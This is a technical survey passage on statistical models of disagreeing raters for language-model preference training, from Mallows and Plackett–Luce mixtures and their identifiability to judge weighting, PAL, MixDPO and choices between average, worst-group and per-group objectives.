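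A Dirichlet process mixture does not need a fixed $k$. Marina Meilă and Harr Chen introduced one for the generalised Mallows model in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models* (2012), and *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) adds one to the Bayesian method of Vitelli and colleagues. A rater joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size times the probability of the rater's ranking in that group. The rater starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant, called the concentration, times the average probability of the ranking over all possible centres.

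Suppose that 99 raters form one group centred on A≻B≻C≻D with $\phi=0.5$, the concentration is 1, and the next rater reports D≻C≻B≻A. The existing group has weight $99\times0.00317=0.314$ and a new group has weight $1/24=0.042$, so the rater starts a new group with probability 0.12. A sampler redraws every rater's group in this way over many rounds, and the share of rounds with a given number of groups estimates the probability of that number. The developer chooses the concentration, or a prior for it, instead of $k$, and a higher concentration produces more groups.

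### What theory guarantees

Expectation–maximisation is not guaranteed to find the true groups. Theorists have looked for algorithms that are, and for the conditions under which the groups are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them.

Awasthi and colleagues point out that single comparisons can't reveal two equal, opposed groups like those above, because the groups split evenly on every pair. Longer reports do reveal them. In the running example, A and D each come first in 30% of rankings, more often than B or C, but A and B share the top two places in 24% of rankings, and A and D in only 11%.

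The algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues uses the top three places of each ranking. In one Mallows model, the probability that three given answers fill these places, in any order, is a constant times the product of their chances of coming first. In a mixture of two models, it is a sum of two such products. A table of these probabilities for every three answers can usually be split into the two products in only one way, whereas a table for pairs can be split in many. The split gives each answer's chance of coming first in each group, from which the algorithm finds the group's dispersion and the top of its central ranking. It then works out the remaining places. It handles cases where the split is not unique separately.

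This was the first proof that a mixture of two Mallows models is identifiable. It holds however close the centres are, and the number of rankings required is polynomial in the number of answers, but the exponents are very large. For ten answers, groups of equal size and $\phi=0.5$, the theorem applies only when the estimates are accurate to about $6\times10^{-27}$, which no survey could achieve. The simulations above are better evidence that the method is usable.

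*Efficiently Learning Mixtures of Mallows Models* (Liu and Moitra, 2018) extended the result to any fixed number of groups, $k$. The extension requires the groups' distributions to differ noticeably from one another and from random ordering. It also requires at least $10k^2$ answers to rank, which is 40 for two groups and 90 for three, whereas OpenAI's raters ordered at most nine. If the groups differ clearly in dispersion, $10k$ answers are enough, but that is still 20 for two groups.

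They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about $(1/t)^{2k-1}$ rankings to learn each of the $k$ groups to within $t$, where $t$ is the smallest total variation distance between any two groups. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. At $t=0.1$, the bound is about 1,000 rankings for two groups, 100,000 for three and ten million for four.

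Mao and Wu (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, ask how many comparisons from the same rater must be seen together. If there are $k$ groups and all raters within a group share the same ranking, the answer is $\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor+1$, where the brackets mean rounding down. Two or three groups therefore require two comparisons, and four to seven groups require three. The logarithm arises because each comparison can split the remaining groups in two, and the smaller part has at most half of them. After $\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor$ comparisons, one group is isolated, and its ranking can be found by adding one further comparison at a time.

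With scatter, Mao and Wu prove that the number of rankings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers, as it does for a single centre. They assume that all groups have the same dispersion and that its value is known. The three guarantees compare as follows:

| Result | Groups | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | 2 | None on how far apart the centres are | Polynomial in $n$, with very high powers |
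| Liu and Moitra | Any fixed $k$ | $n\ge10k^2$, and groups differ from each other and from random ordering | Polynomial in $n$, with powers that grow with $k$ |
| Mao and Wu | Any fixed $k$ | One known $\phi$ for all groups | Rankings grow with $\log n$, running time with $n^{2(k^2+k+2)}$ |

The logarithm does not show what sample sizes are feasible, because the bound for two groups also contains the factor $e^{54^7}$, a number with more than 500 billion digits. Mao and Wu's result for heavy scatter is more informative. With $k$ equal groups and a short list, the number of rankings needed grows like $(1/(1-\phi))^{2\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor+2}$ as $\phi$ approaches 1. Raising $\phi$ from 0.90 to 0.95 then multiplies the number of raters needed by about 4 for one group, 16 for two or three groups, and 64 for four to seven.

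Assuming a known dispersion makes the problem much easier. If 53.3% of raters prefer A to B and the developer knows that $\phi=0.5$ in every group, the larger group must have 60% of the raters, because $0.6\times\tfrac23+0.4\times\tfrac13=0.533$. If $\phi$ is unknown, a single group with $\phi=0.88$ could also explain the figure. Mao and Wu expect their logarithmic result to hold when the dispersion is unknown but the same in every group. They leave open how to extend it to groups with different dispersions, and note that such groups are not identifiable with only two answers.

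### When short rankings hide the groups

An example in *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the length of a ranking matters. Suppose half of the raters always report A≻B≻C≻D and half always report B≻A≻D≻C. A second population splits evenly between A≻B≻D≻C and B≻A≻C≻D. If each rater orders only three of the four answers, nobody can tell the populations apart:

| Answers shown | Orders in the first population | Orders in the second population |
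|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A≻B≻C and B≻A≻C | A≻B≻C and B≻A≻C |
| A, B, D | A≻B≻D and B≻A≻D | A≻B≻D and B≻A≻D |
| A, C, D | A≻C≻D and A≻D≻C | A≻D≻C and A≻C≻D |
| B, C, D | B≻C≻D and B≻D≻C | B≻D≻C and B≻C≻D |

The two populations differ in which preferences occur together. In the first, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers C to D, while in the second, everyone who prefers A to B prefers D to C. Two comparisons from the same rater, A with B and C with D, would reveal the difference. Mao and Wu generalise the example to $k$ groups, where rankings of fewer than $2\lfloor\log_2k\rfloor+2$ answers can look exactly the same for different populations. This threshold is four answers for two or three groups and six for four to seven groups.

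The match is exact only when the groups have no scatter. At $\phi=0.5$, the order A≻C≻D has probability 0.324 in the first population and 0.305 in the second, because B affects how often A, C and D change places even when raters don't report where they rank B. The difference is small, so it would take about 870 rankings of A, C and D, on average, to make the data 20 times as probable under the right population as under the wrong one. About 120 complete rankings would be enough. It would also be enough to have each of 120 raters compare A with B and C with D, because those two comparisons contain everything in a complete ranking that distinguishes these populations.

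Plackett–Luce mixtures have a similar limit. Zhibing Zhao, Peter Piech and Lirong Xia prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) that rankings of $m$ answers can't always identify $k$ groups if $m\le2k-1$. Even complete rankings of three answers can therefore fail for two groups. In the following example, each group's strengths add up to 1, and B and C share equally what A leaves over:

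| | Share of raters and A's strength | A first | A second | A third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70% with 0.4, 30% with 0.8 | 0.520 | 0.293 | 0.187 |
| Population 2 | 20% with 0.2, 80% with 0.6 | 0.520 | 0.293 | 0.187 |

B and C are interchangeable, so a ranking's probability depends only on A's place, and the two populations give every ranking the same probability. The general proof works the same way. When all answers but one are equally strong, a group's distribution is determined by $m$ numbers, one for each place the remaining answer can take. With $2k$ such groups and $2k>m$, some weighted combination of their distributions must cancel out. The groups with positive weights form one mixture, and those with negative weights form another with the same distribution over rankings.

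Zhao, Piech and Xia also prove that such coincidences have probability zero if one picks the parameters at random, provided there are $m \ge 6$ answers and at most $\lfloor(m-2)/2\rfloor!$ groups. For nine answers this allows six groups, although the strict guarantee already fails at five. No such result holds for pairs, because one-off comparisons of A and B reveal only a single percentage. A later paper, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), studies the same question for partial reports such as top-$k$ lists.

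### A mixture of language models

MoPLEx applies a Plackett–Luce mixture to rankings of AI answers. Each group has its own policy, and as in DPO, the policy's implied rewards $h_\theta(x,y)$ serve as the scores. To save memory, the $k$ policies share one base model and differ only in small sets of added weights called adapters. Training uses expectation–maximisation, which first computes the probability that each ranking came from each group, then trains every group's adapter on all the rankings, weighted by these probabilities. All the adapters start from the same model, so at first every ranking is assigned equally to every group, and only randomness in training can make the groups differ.

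Li and colleagues first confirmed the length problem on artificial data. Every answer was a list of $k$ whole numbers, and raters in group $c$ ranked the answers by the $c$-th number. When each ranking covered only two answers, a small language model assigned raters to three or four groups no better than chance, even with 100,000 rankings. It became more accurate with longer rankings.

Part of this failure is unavoidable. A single comparison between two outputs has two possible outcomes, and even a perfect method can assign only one group to each outcome, so with four equally sized groups it would be right at most half the time. Learning what the groups prefer and working out who belongs to them are separate problems, and both are harder when each person reports only a few preferences.

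To lengthen the rankings, Li and colleagues have the base model write additional answers to each prompt and place them all, unordered, below the ones that annotators ranked. A ranking of four answers becomes a top-4 list from a larger set. They assume that the untrained model's answers are worse than the originals. To check this, they scored the added answers with models trained on UltraFeedback's rankings. Over 81% scored below the existing answers, and none reached the top two places. The remaining fifth or so are in the wrong place, but the method assumes their placement is correct for every group.

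They also prove that adding at least $k$ answers with distinct scores makes the mixture identifiable. The proof relies on how often each group ranks an added answer first, but the training data contain no such rankings because the method puts every added answer at the bottom. Since the additions don't depend on the rater's group, they can't provide any information about it beyond what was in the original ranking. They may still help in other ways, for example by giving each policy more examples of poor answers to avoid.

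Longer rankings cost more, because the computer has to run every group's policy on every answer. MoPLEx does this for only a few "anchor" answers. For each anchor $y_0$, it computes the score and how the score would change with small changes to the input embedding $e$, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. It then estimates the score of another answer $y$ as

$$h_\theta(x,y)\approx h_\theta(x,y_0)+\nabla_e h_\theta(x,y_0)\cdot\big(e(x,y)-e(x,y_0)\big)$$

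and averages the estimates from all the anchors. Li and colleagues report errors below 5% on models with up to 34 billion parameters. The figure is a squared relative error, though, so for the most distant answers they tested, the typical error is about 22% of the score. This seems to do little harm. On UltraFeedback, exact computation raised the accuracy of the predicted rankings only from 75.0% to 75.6%, while the shortcut halved the memory needed.

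### Results and what the groups were

Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on two datasets with known groups, using a base model with 0.6 billion parameters. Clustering accuracy is the share of test rankings that a method assigns to the right group, after matching its groups to the true ones as favourably as possible. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that it orders correctly. MiCRo, MaxMin-RLHF and EM-DPO fit mixtures of Bradley–Terry models, while DPO and its extension LiPO fit a single model:

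| Method | Clustering, UltraFeedback | Clustering, Persona | Ranking, UltraFeedback | Ranking, Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| LiPO | – | – | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The paper's headline gains, 43.7% in clustering and 15.2% in ranking, are differences in percentage points. The clustering figure is the lead over the best competitor on UltraFeedback, and the lead on Persona is 37.5 points. The ranking figure is the average of an 11.7-point lead over LiPO on UltraFeedback and an 18.7-point lead over DPO on Persona.

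The competing mixtures found essentially no groups. Guessing would score 25% on UltraFeedback's four groups and 8% on Persona's 12, but with only 258 test rankings, the favourable matching raises the Persona figure to roughly 19%.

Ranking length does not explain most of MoPLEx's lead over these mixtures. When Li and colleagues split the rankings into pairs and used Bradley–Terry within their own method, ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback fell only to 71.6%, still 11 points above the best of the three mixtures. Leaving out the added answers lowered it to 70.7%, and fitting one group instead of four lowered it to 65.5%. The last comparison is the best evidence for the mixture itself because it changes only the number of groups. However, the test may favour mixtures because, as the paper describes it, the fitted mixture assigns each test ranking to a group using probabilities that depend on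 that ranking, which the group's policy then has to predict.

It isn't clear that any of the groups consists of real raters. The four UltraFeedback groups are the criteria on which GPT-4 scored the answers. Li and colleagues kept only prompts on which the four criteria produce different rankings. With one ranking per criterion, the 4,512 rankings would come from 1,128 prompts, less than 2% of the dataset, so the groups conflict far more in this sample than they usually do.

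The 12 Persona groups are demographic profiles combining two age ranges, two sexes and four races. They are probably synthetic, since the dataset's makers call it a "reproducible testbed" and Li and colleagues don't mention real people matching the profiles. The clustering result is suspicious because each ranking covers only two answers. With 12 equally common profiles and two possible verdicts, even a perfect method could identify the profile only one time in six, unless the prompts or answers also revealed it. To reach 57.1% accuracy, the method must have used differences between the texts paired with different profiles, which real raters judging a common set of answers would not provide.

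In the Persona tests, ranking accuracy rose from 65.2% with four groups to 76.4% with 12, the true number, and stayed there with 16. It also rose from 65.1% with 20 answers per ranking to 76.4% with 26, roughly where the limit $m\le2k-1$ stops applying to 12 groups. MoPLEx treats every ranking as if it came from a new rater. Pooling each profile's rankings would have been a natural comparison. With real annotators, pooling would provide information about their groups that adding answers to each ranking cannot.

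In an appendix, Li and colleagues sketch how to replace Plackett–Luce with Mallows components. They use the reverse major index, as Tang and Feng do, and give each group its own dispersion $\phi_c(x)$ for every prompt. They report no experiment with this version and don't explain how to estimate the dispersions or smooth the distance for gradient training.

Good dispersion values would matter more in such a mixture than in Tang and Feng's single policy, where they only set each prompt's weight. In a mixture, they determine how strongly a ranking counts as evidence of the rater's group. With the Kendall distance and two opposed groups, a rater who gives B≻A≻C≻D belongs to the A-first group with probability 0.94 at $\phi=0.5$ but only 0.60 at $\phi=0.9$. If a developer took $\phi_c(x)$ from the entropy proxy, prompts with formulaic answers would heavily influence how raters are grouped, although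 verdicts on those answers are weak evidence of taste.

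## Modelling each rater, and choosing what to train on

A mixture model treats everyone in a group alike, but raters also differ individually. Some judge more carefully than others, and some have preferences that don't match any group's central ranking. Models with parameters for each rater can represent these differences, but people still have to decide whose preferences a language model should follow.

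### One centre, different dispersions

The simplest extension keeps one central ranking per prompt and gives each rater $i$ a dispersion $\phi_i$:

$$P_i(\mu\mid x)=\frac{\phi_i^{\,d(\mu,\,\mu_0(\cdot\mid x))}}{Z(\phi_i)}.$$

If the dispersions are known, the best centre for a prompt is a weighted Kemeny ranking, which minimises $\sum_i(-\log\phi_i)\,d(\mu_i,\mu)$. A rater's weight, $-\log\phi_i$, is 1.61 at $\phi_i=0.2$, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.22 at 0.8, so three raters at 0.2 can outvote 20 at 0.8.

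Estimating $\phi_i$ requires a record of who gave each ranking, many rankings per rater, and more than a few raters per prompt. Suppose the same three raters, all with $\phi=0.5$, rank four answers to every prompt. The likelihood is higher with one rater's $\phi_i$ at zero and the other two at about 0.73 than with the Kemeny rankings as the consensus and the same dispersion for all three. Maximum likelihood would therefore treat one rater's rankings as always correct, even though all three raters are equally reliable. A prior that keeps $\phi_i$ away from zero reduces this risk.

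### Weighting AI judges

Recent work on rater reliability mostly concerns language models that judge other models' answers. It uses scores instead of central rankings:

$$P_k(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(\kappa_k\,[r(x,y)-r(x,y')]\big).$$

The sensitivity $\kappa_k$ measures how strongly judge $k$ responds to a difference in score. It corresponds to $-\log\phi_i$, the log-odds that a Mallows rater orders two neighbouring items correctly.

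Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, fit this model to eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. (They divide by a judge's parameter instead of multiplying, and call the method BT-σ.) The judges compared every pair of summaries of 100 news articles, with 16 summaries per article, and every pair of replies in 60 dialogues, with six replies each. The fit uses no human labels. It takes each judge's probability for a verdict from the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores:

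| Method | Summaries | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, all judges equal | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Bradley–Terry with a sensitivity per judge | 0.505 | 0.598 |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting a common set of scores, and the sensitivities add about 0.01. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 on the summaries alone, although a developer without human labels would not know which judge to pick. Across the eight judges, the estimated sensitivity tracked consistency more closely than accuracy, correlating at 0.90 with freedom from cycles and at 0.72 with agreement with people.

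Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use the same formula to rank whole models. They prove that the data determine the scores up to a constant and a common scale, unless the models are all equally good. In simulations, treating unequal judges as equal produced confidence intervals that missed the true scores more often as data accumulated, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate.

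In one pool of eight judges, the estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.046, which is close to guessing, to 3.511. On 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, weighting the judges raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.995. Xu and colleagues highlight that it also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, but GPT-4 scored 0.728 against the runner-up's 0.725, and their intervals overlap almost completely. They also report that weighting narrowed the intervals by about 5%, but it narrowed the range of scores by about a third, so the intervals are wider relative to that range.

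### How a reliability weight silences a minority

These models assume that anyone who departs from the shared order does so by mistake. In the earlier example, 60% of raters centre on A≻B≻C≻D and 40% on the reverse, both groups have $\phi=0.5$, and fitting one dispersion for everybody gave $\phi\approx0.88$. If raters keep their group across many prompts and each has their own dispersion, the fitted centre is still the majority's order, and majority raters get their true value of 0.5. Minority raters are on average 4.36 swaps from that centre, further than the 3 expected from guessing, so their best-fitting $\phi_i$ is 1 and their weight is zero. They are therefore modelled as guessing, although they are as careful as the majority.

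A much smaller disagreement has the same effect. The earlier rater who alone spots a factual error in A centres on B≻C≻D≻A with $\phi=0.5$. This rater agrees with the others on the order of B, C and D, but the mean distance of this rater's rankings from the others' centre is 3.17, so the weight is again zero.

The model could detect a rater whose preferences are exactly opposed if it allowed $\phi_i$ above 1, because a Mallows model with $\phi=2$ around one ranking is the same as one with $\phi=0.5$ around its reverse. The score-based equivalent is a negative sensitivity. Xu and colleagues allow only positive sensitivities, so a rater with opposite tastes looks like one who chooses at random. Qian and colleagues point out that their method can give a consistent minority more weight, but that without ground truth nobody can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority. Repeated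 judgments would at least distinguish raters who consistently disagree with the majority from careless ones.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add a term for systematic disagreement. The log-odds that judge $k$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ become

$$\kappa_k\,[r(y)-r(y')]+u_k\cdot[v(y)-v(y')],$$

where $v(y)$ is a short list of numbers describing an item and $u_k$ describes how judge $k$ responds to them beyond the consensus. In their example, A is correct but terse code, B is polished code with a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. An expert ranks A≻B≻C and two generalists rank B≻A≻C. Pooling all three gives A a 31% chance of beating B, and more data only makes that conclusion firmer. No positive sensitivity can represent the expert's reversal, but the extra term can.

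The term also improves predictions for real judges. The table shows the share of held-out verdicts that each model predicted correctly:

| Data | Pooled Bradley–Terry | With sensitivities | With systematic disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues' own data | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Sensitivities barely help here because a positive $\kappa_k$ changes how confident a prediction is but not which answer it favours. The gain from the extra term suggests that, at least in the three public datasets, much of the disagreement between these judges is about which answer is better.

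The consensus in this model is still the average of the judges' scores, so a large enough faction can dominate it. When Yu and colleagues added a source with a fixed bias and about as many comparisons as the whole panel, the new consensus correlated with the original at only 0.17 on Chatbot Arena and at −0.33 on Xu and colleagues' data. The method also requires each judge to compare the same items repeatedly, which is easy when programs compare 20 language models but impractical when people compare four answers to one prompt.

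### A ranking or an ideal for every rater

A Bayesian Mallows model can go further and give each rater a settled ranking $\nu$ of their own. Suppose that settled rankings scatter around the shared centre with dispersion $\phi$, and that a rater's reports $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m$ on the same answers scatter around $\nu$ with dispersion $\phi_{\text{err}}$. Then

$$P(\nu\mid\mu_1,\dots,\mu_m)\ \propto\ \phi^{\,d(\nu,\mu_0)}\,\phi_{\text{err}}^{\,\sum_j d(\mu_j,\nu)}.$$

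If both dispersions are 0.5, the shared centre is A≻B≻C≻D, and a rater reports D≻C≻B≻A once, then all 24 rankings are equally likely to be the rater's own, because the report and the centre are exact opposites with equal weight. The probability that the rater's own ranking is D≻C≻B≻A rises to 0.20 after a second identical report and 0.46 after a third. Repetition therefore makes it more likely that the report reflects the rater's taste rather than a mistake. The Bayesian method of Vitelli and colleagues also estimates a complete ranking for every rater from partial reports, but it assumes that those reports contain no errors, so it has no counterpart to $\phi_{\text{err}}$.

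Separate rankings of each prompt's answers do not carry over to new prompts. PAL, by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one behind MallowsPO), connects them through what each rater finds ideal. It places answers in a space learned from the language model's internal representation of the text, and gives every rater $i$ an ideal point $a_i$ in that space. The closer an answer is to the point, the more the rater likes it. With a logistic link, one version of the model is

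$$P_i(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(\|f(x,y')-f(a_i)\|^2-\|f(x,y)-f(a_i)\|^2\big),\qquad a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,p_k.$$

Here $f$ is a learned mapping, the $p_k$ are $K$ prototypes shared by all raters, and the weights $w_{ik}$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The distance is between an answer and a rater's ideal, not between two rankings.

Suppose only length matters and the two prototypes are 100 and 500 words. A rater with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal of 200 words and prefers an answer of 150 words to one of 300. A two-group mixture would have to assign this rater to one extreme or the other, whereas PAL can represent the continuum of tastes that the five-country survey suggested. The geometry also allows at most seven of the 24 possible orders of four answers that differ only in length, and none of them ranks both the shortest and the longest answer above the other two.

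PAL trains the mapping, prototypes and weights together on comparisons that record which rater made them. For a new rater, it keeps the mapping and prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than training a separate model would. Chen and colleagues report that PAL is about as accurate as much larger reward models on summaries. The evidence for distinct tastes in text comes from a partly synthetic dataset built on artificial personas, so it shows that PAL can find differences deliberately built into the data.

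### Varying only the strength of preference

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, avoid the need for rater identities. In DPO, $\beta$ determines how sharply preferences respond to the policy's log-probability ratios. MixDPO draws it from a distribution $p(\beta)$, learned along with the policy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)\Big],$$

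where $\Delta_\theta$ is the difference between the two answers' log-probability ratios. If $\Delta_\theta=20$ and $\beta$ is always 0.1, the implied probability of the preferred answer is 0.88. If $\beta$ is 0.05 for half of the raters and 0.15 for the rest, it is 0.84, since the weaker preferences lose more certainty than the stronger ones gain.

Imai and colleagues compared two families of distributions with DPO, training Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers to 425 test prompts against those of the same model before preference training:

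| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic dialogues, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The gamma version of MixDPO achieved the headline gain of 11.2 points on PRISM with Pythia. The same version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic's dialogues, while the log-normal version never did worse than DPO. DPO kept $\beta$ at 0.1 in these comparisons, but MixDPO could change both the average and the spread of $\beta$, so a better average may explain part of the gain.

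Imai and colleagues also interpret the variance of $\beta$ as a measure of how much a dataset's preferences vary. The variance fell quickly on Anthropic's dialogues and stayed higher on the other two datasets. But Anthropic's data mix judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which Siththaranjan and colleagues found to conflict. The measure can miss such conflicts because $\beta$ is always positive, so raters in the model can differ in how strongly they prefer the better answer, but not in which answer they consider better. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

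The models in this section need different records from the people who collect the data:

| Model | What varies between raters | What the data must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Mallows with $\phi_i$, or scores with $\kappa_k$ | Care | Rater identities, many verdicts each |
| Yu and colleagues' model | Care and systematic taste | Rater identities, repeated comparisons of the same items |
| Individual Mallows rankings with errors | The ranking itself | Rater identities, repeated rankings of the same answers |
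| PAL | The ideal answer | Rater identities, several comparisons each |
| MixDPO | Strength of preference | Ordinary anonymous pairs |

None of them needs covariates such as a rater's age or country, though these would help predict the preferences of someone who has not yet judged anything. For such a person, PAL uses the average of the raters it has data on.

### What each choice does to the 60/40 population

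Even a perfect model of every rater leaves open what the language model should do when they disagree. The 60/40 population makes the options concrete. Let each group's rewards, from its best answer to its worst, be log 8, log 4, log 2 and 0, so that raters still order neighbours correctly two times in three. Let the reference policy give all four answers the same probability, and set $\beta=1$. The best policy under each objective is then:

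| Training objective | Probability of A, B, C, D | Mean rank of the answer, for the 60% | For the 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's rewards only | 0.53, 0.27, 0.13, 0.07 | 1.73 | 3.27 |
| DPO on pooled pairs | 0.29, 0.26, 0.23, 0.21 | 2.36 | 2.64 |
| Average reward | 0.30, 0.26, 0.23, 0.20 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| Worst-off group's reward | 0.25 each | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| A policy for each group | Each group's own order | 1.73 | 1.73 |

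A lower mean rank is better. A developer who trains on the centre of the model with a separate dispersion for each rater also gets the result in the first row, because that model gives the minority no weight.

### Training on the average

DPO and the average reward nearly agree here because both groups feel equally strongly. Shirali and colleagues give an example where they favour different answers. Ninety per cent of users slightly prefer the second of two answers, with a reward of 1 against 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive, with a reward of −10 against 0.5. The first answer has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but DPO favours the second because it wins 56% of comparisons.

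They argue that a single policy should maximise the average reward. Comparisons fix each group's rewards only up to an additive constant, so any rule for combining the groups has to order the answers the same way whatever those constants are. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums meet this requirement. Equal weight for every user is the natural choice, though sortition weights also give a weighted sum.

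Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal raters' average reward. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous model of how rewards become choices, and ask how much information about raters would help. Pairs of verdicts from the same person allow an approximate correction. In the 60/40 population, the chance that one rater prefers A to B in two independent comparisons is 0.311, while the square of the overall share of verdicts for A is 0.284. The difference of 0.027 measures how much raters' preferences vary, and the correction uses it to adjust the probabilities in DPO's loss. A developer does not need to show anyone the same pair twice, because a second model can learn these joint probabilities from one person's verdicts on different pairs.

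An exact method needs a verdict from every type of user on every pair. If there are $k$ equally common types and each follows Bradley–Terry, the odds of a unanimous verdict are

$$\frac{P(\text{all prefer }y)}{P(\text{all prefer }y')}=\prod_{u=1}^{k}e^{\,r_u(y)-r_u(y')}=e^{\,k\,[\bar r(y)-\bar r(y')]},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Running DPO on the unanimous pairs alone, with the margin multiplied by $k$, therefore recovers the best policy for the average. All other pairs go to waste. Two types with opposite orders agree about neighbouring answers 44% of the time, but ten types that each split evenly agree on only 0.2% of pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable. With more than three types, any loss of this form that finds the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

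They tested the method on Anthropic's dialogues with three artificial types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Agreement with the true average rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for the policy, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. To build the training set, they drew new verdicts on each pair until all three types agreed, which required many more verdicts than the ordinary data. For practical use, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, relabelling the data with the result and running DPO on that. This discards no verdicts, but it requires knowing the types.

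In a Bradley–Terry model, large reward gaps can mean that people care a great deal or merely that they judge carefully, so averaging rewards can give extra weight to careful judges. If the minority had $\phi=0.2$ instead of 0.5, its reward gap between neighbouring outputs would be log 5. Since 0.4 × log 5 exceeds 0.6 × log 2, the average would follow the minority's order, although nothing in the data shows that the minority has more at stake.

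### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, had earlier proposed to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

They first fit a mixture of reward models by expectation–maximisation and then train one policy on this objective. They motivate this with a lower bound on how far a policy trained on a single reward falls short of a group's own best policy. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of raters shrinks. In an experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews without regard to length.

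No single policy can be best for two groups that want different things. Chakraborty and colleagues call the bound an impossibility result for training on one reward, but their method also produces a single policy and so has the same limit. It does change who bears the loss. In the 60/40 population it leaves the reference policy unchanged, since any move towards one group harms the other. It would do the same with a 99/1 split, because its objective does not include group sizes. This protects a small group that would otherwise suffer serious harm, but it is a weakness if the group is an artefact of the fit. That is a real risk, since this method assigned rankings to groups barely better than chance in the MoPLEx experiments.

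Shirali and colleagues' argument about constants rules the objective out altogether. Adding log 2 to all four of the minority's rewards changes none of its choices, but the majority then counts as worse off, and the best policy shifts until the mean ranks are 2.0 for the majority and 3.0 for the minority. A developer can fix the constants by measuring each group's gain over the reference policy, which is a reasonable convention but can't be derived from the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and regard the choice as a social one. A developer can add that weight within a weighted sum, as in the multi-objective training that *MPO* (2025) describes, where a vector of weights sets how much each reward counts.

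### Training several policies

Separate policies give both groups in the table what they want if the developer can tell which group each user belongs to. In this example, the sorting doesn't have to be very accurate. If each user compares A with B once and receives the policy that their choice suggests, a third of users get the wrong one. The mean rank is still 2.24 for both groups, which is better than either group gets from the average reward or from protecting the worst-off group.

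Real gains may be much smaller, because few populations split into opposites. When Kirk and colleagues tailored models to individual PRISM participants, the participants did not reliably rank those models differently from one trained on everyone. Several policies also take more computation to train and more space to store than one. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A ranking model will fit a central ranking to a group that prefers answers with a factual error just as well as to any other group.
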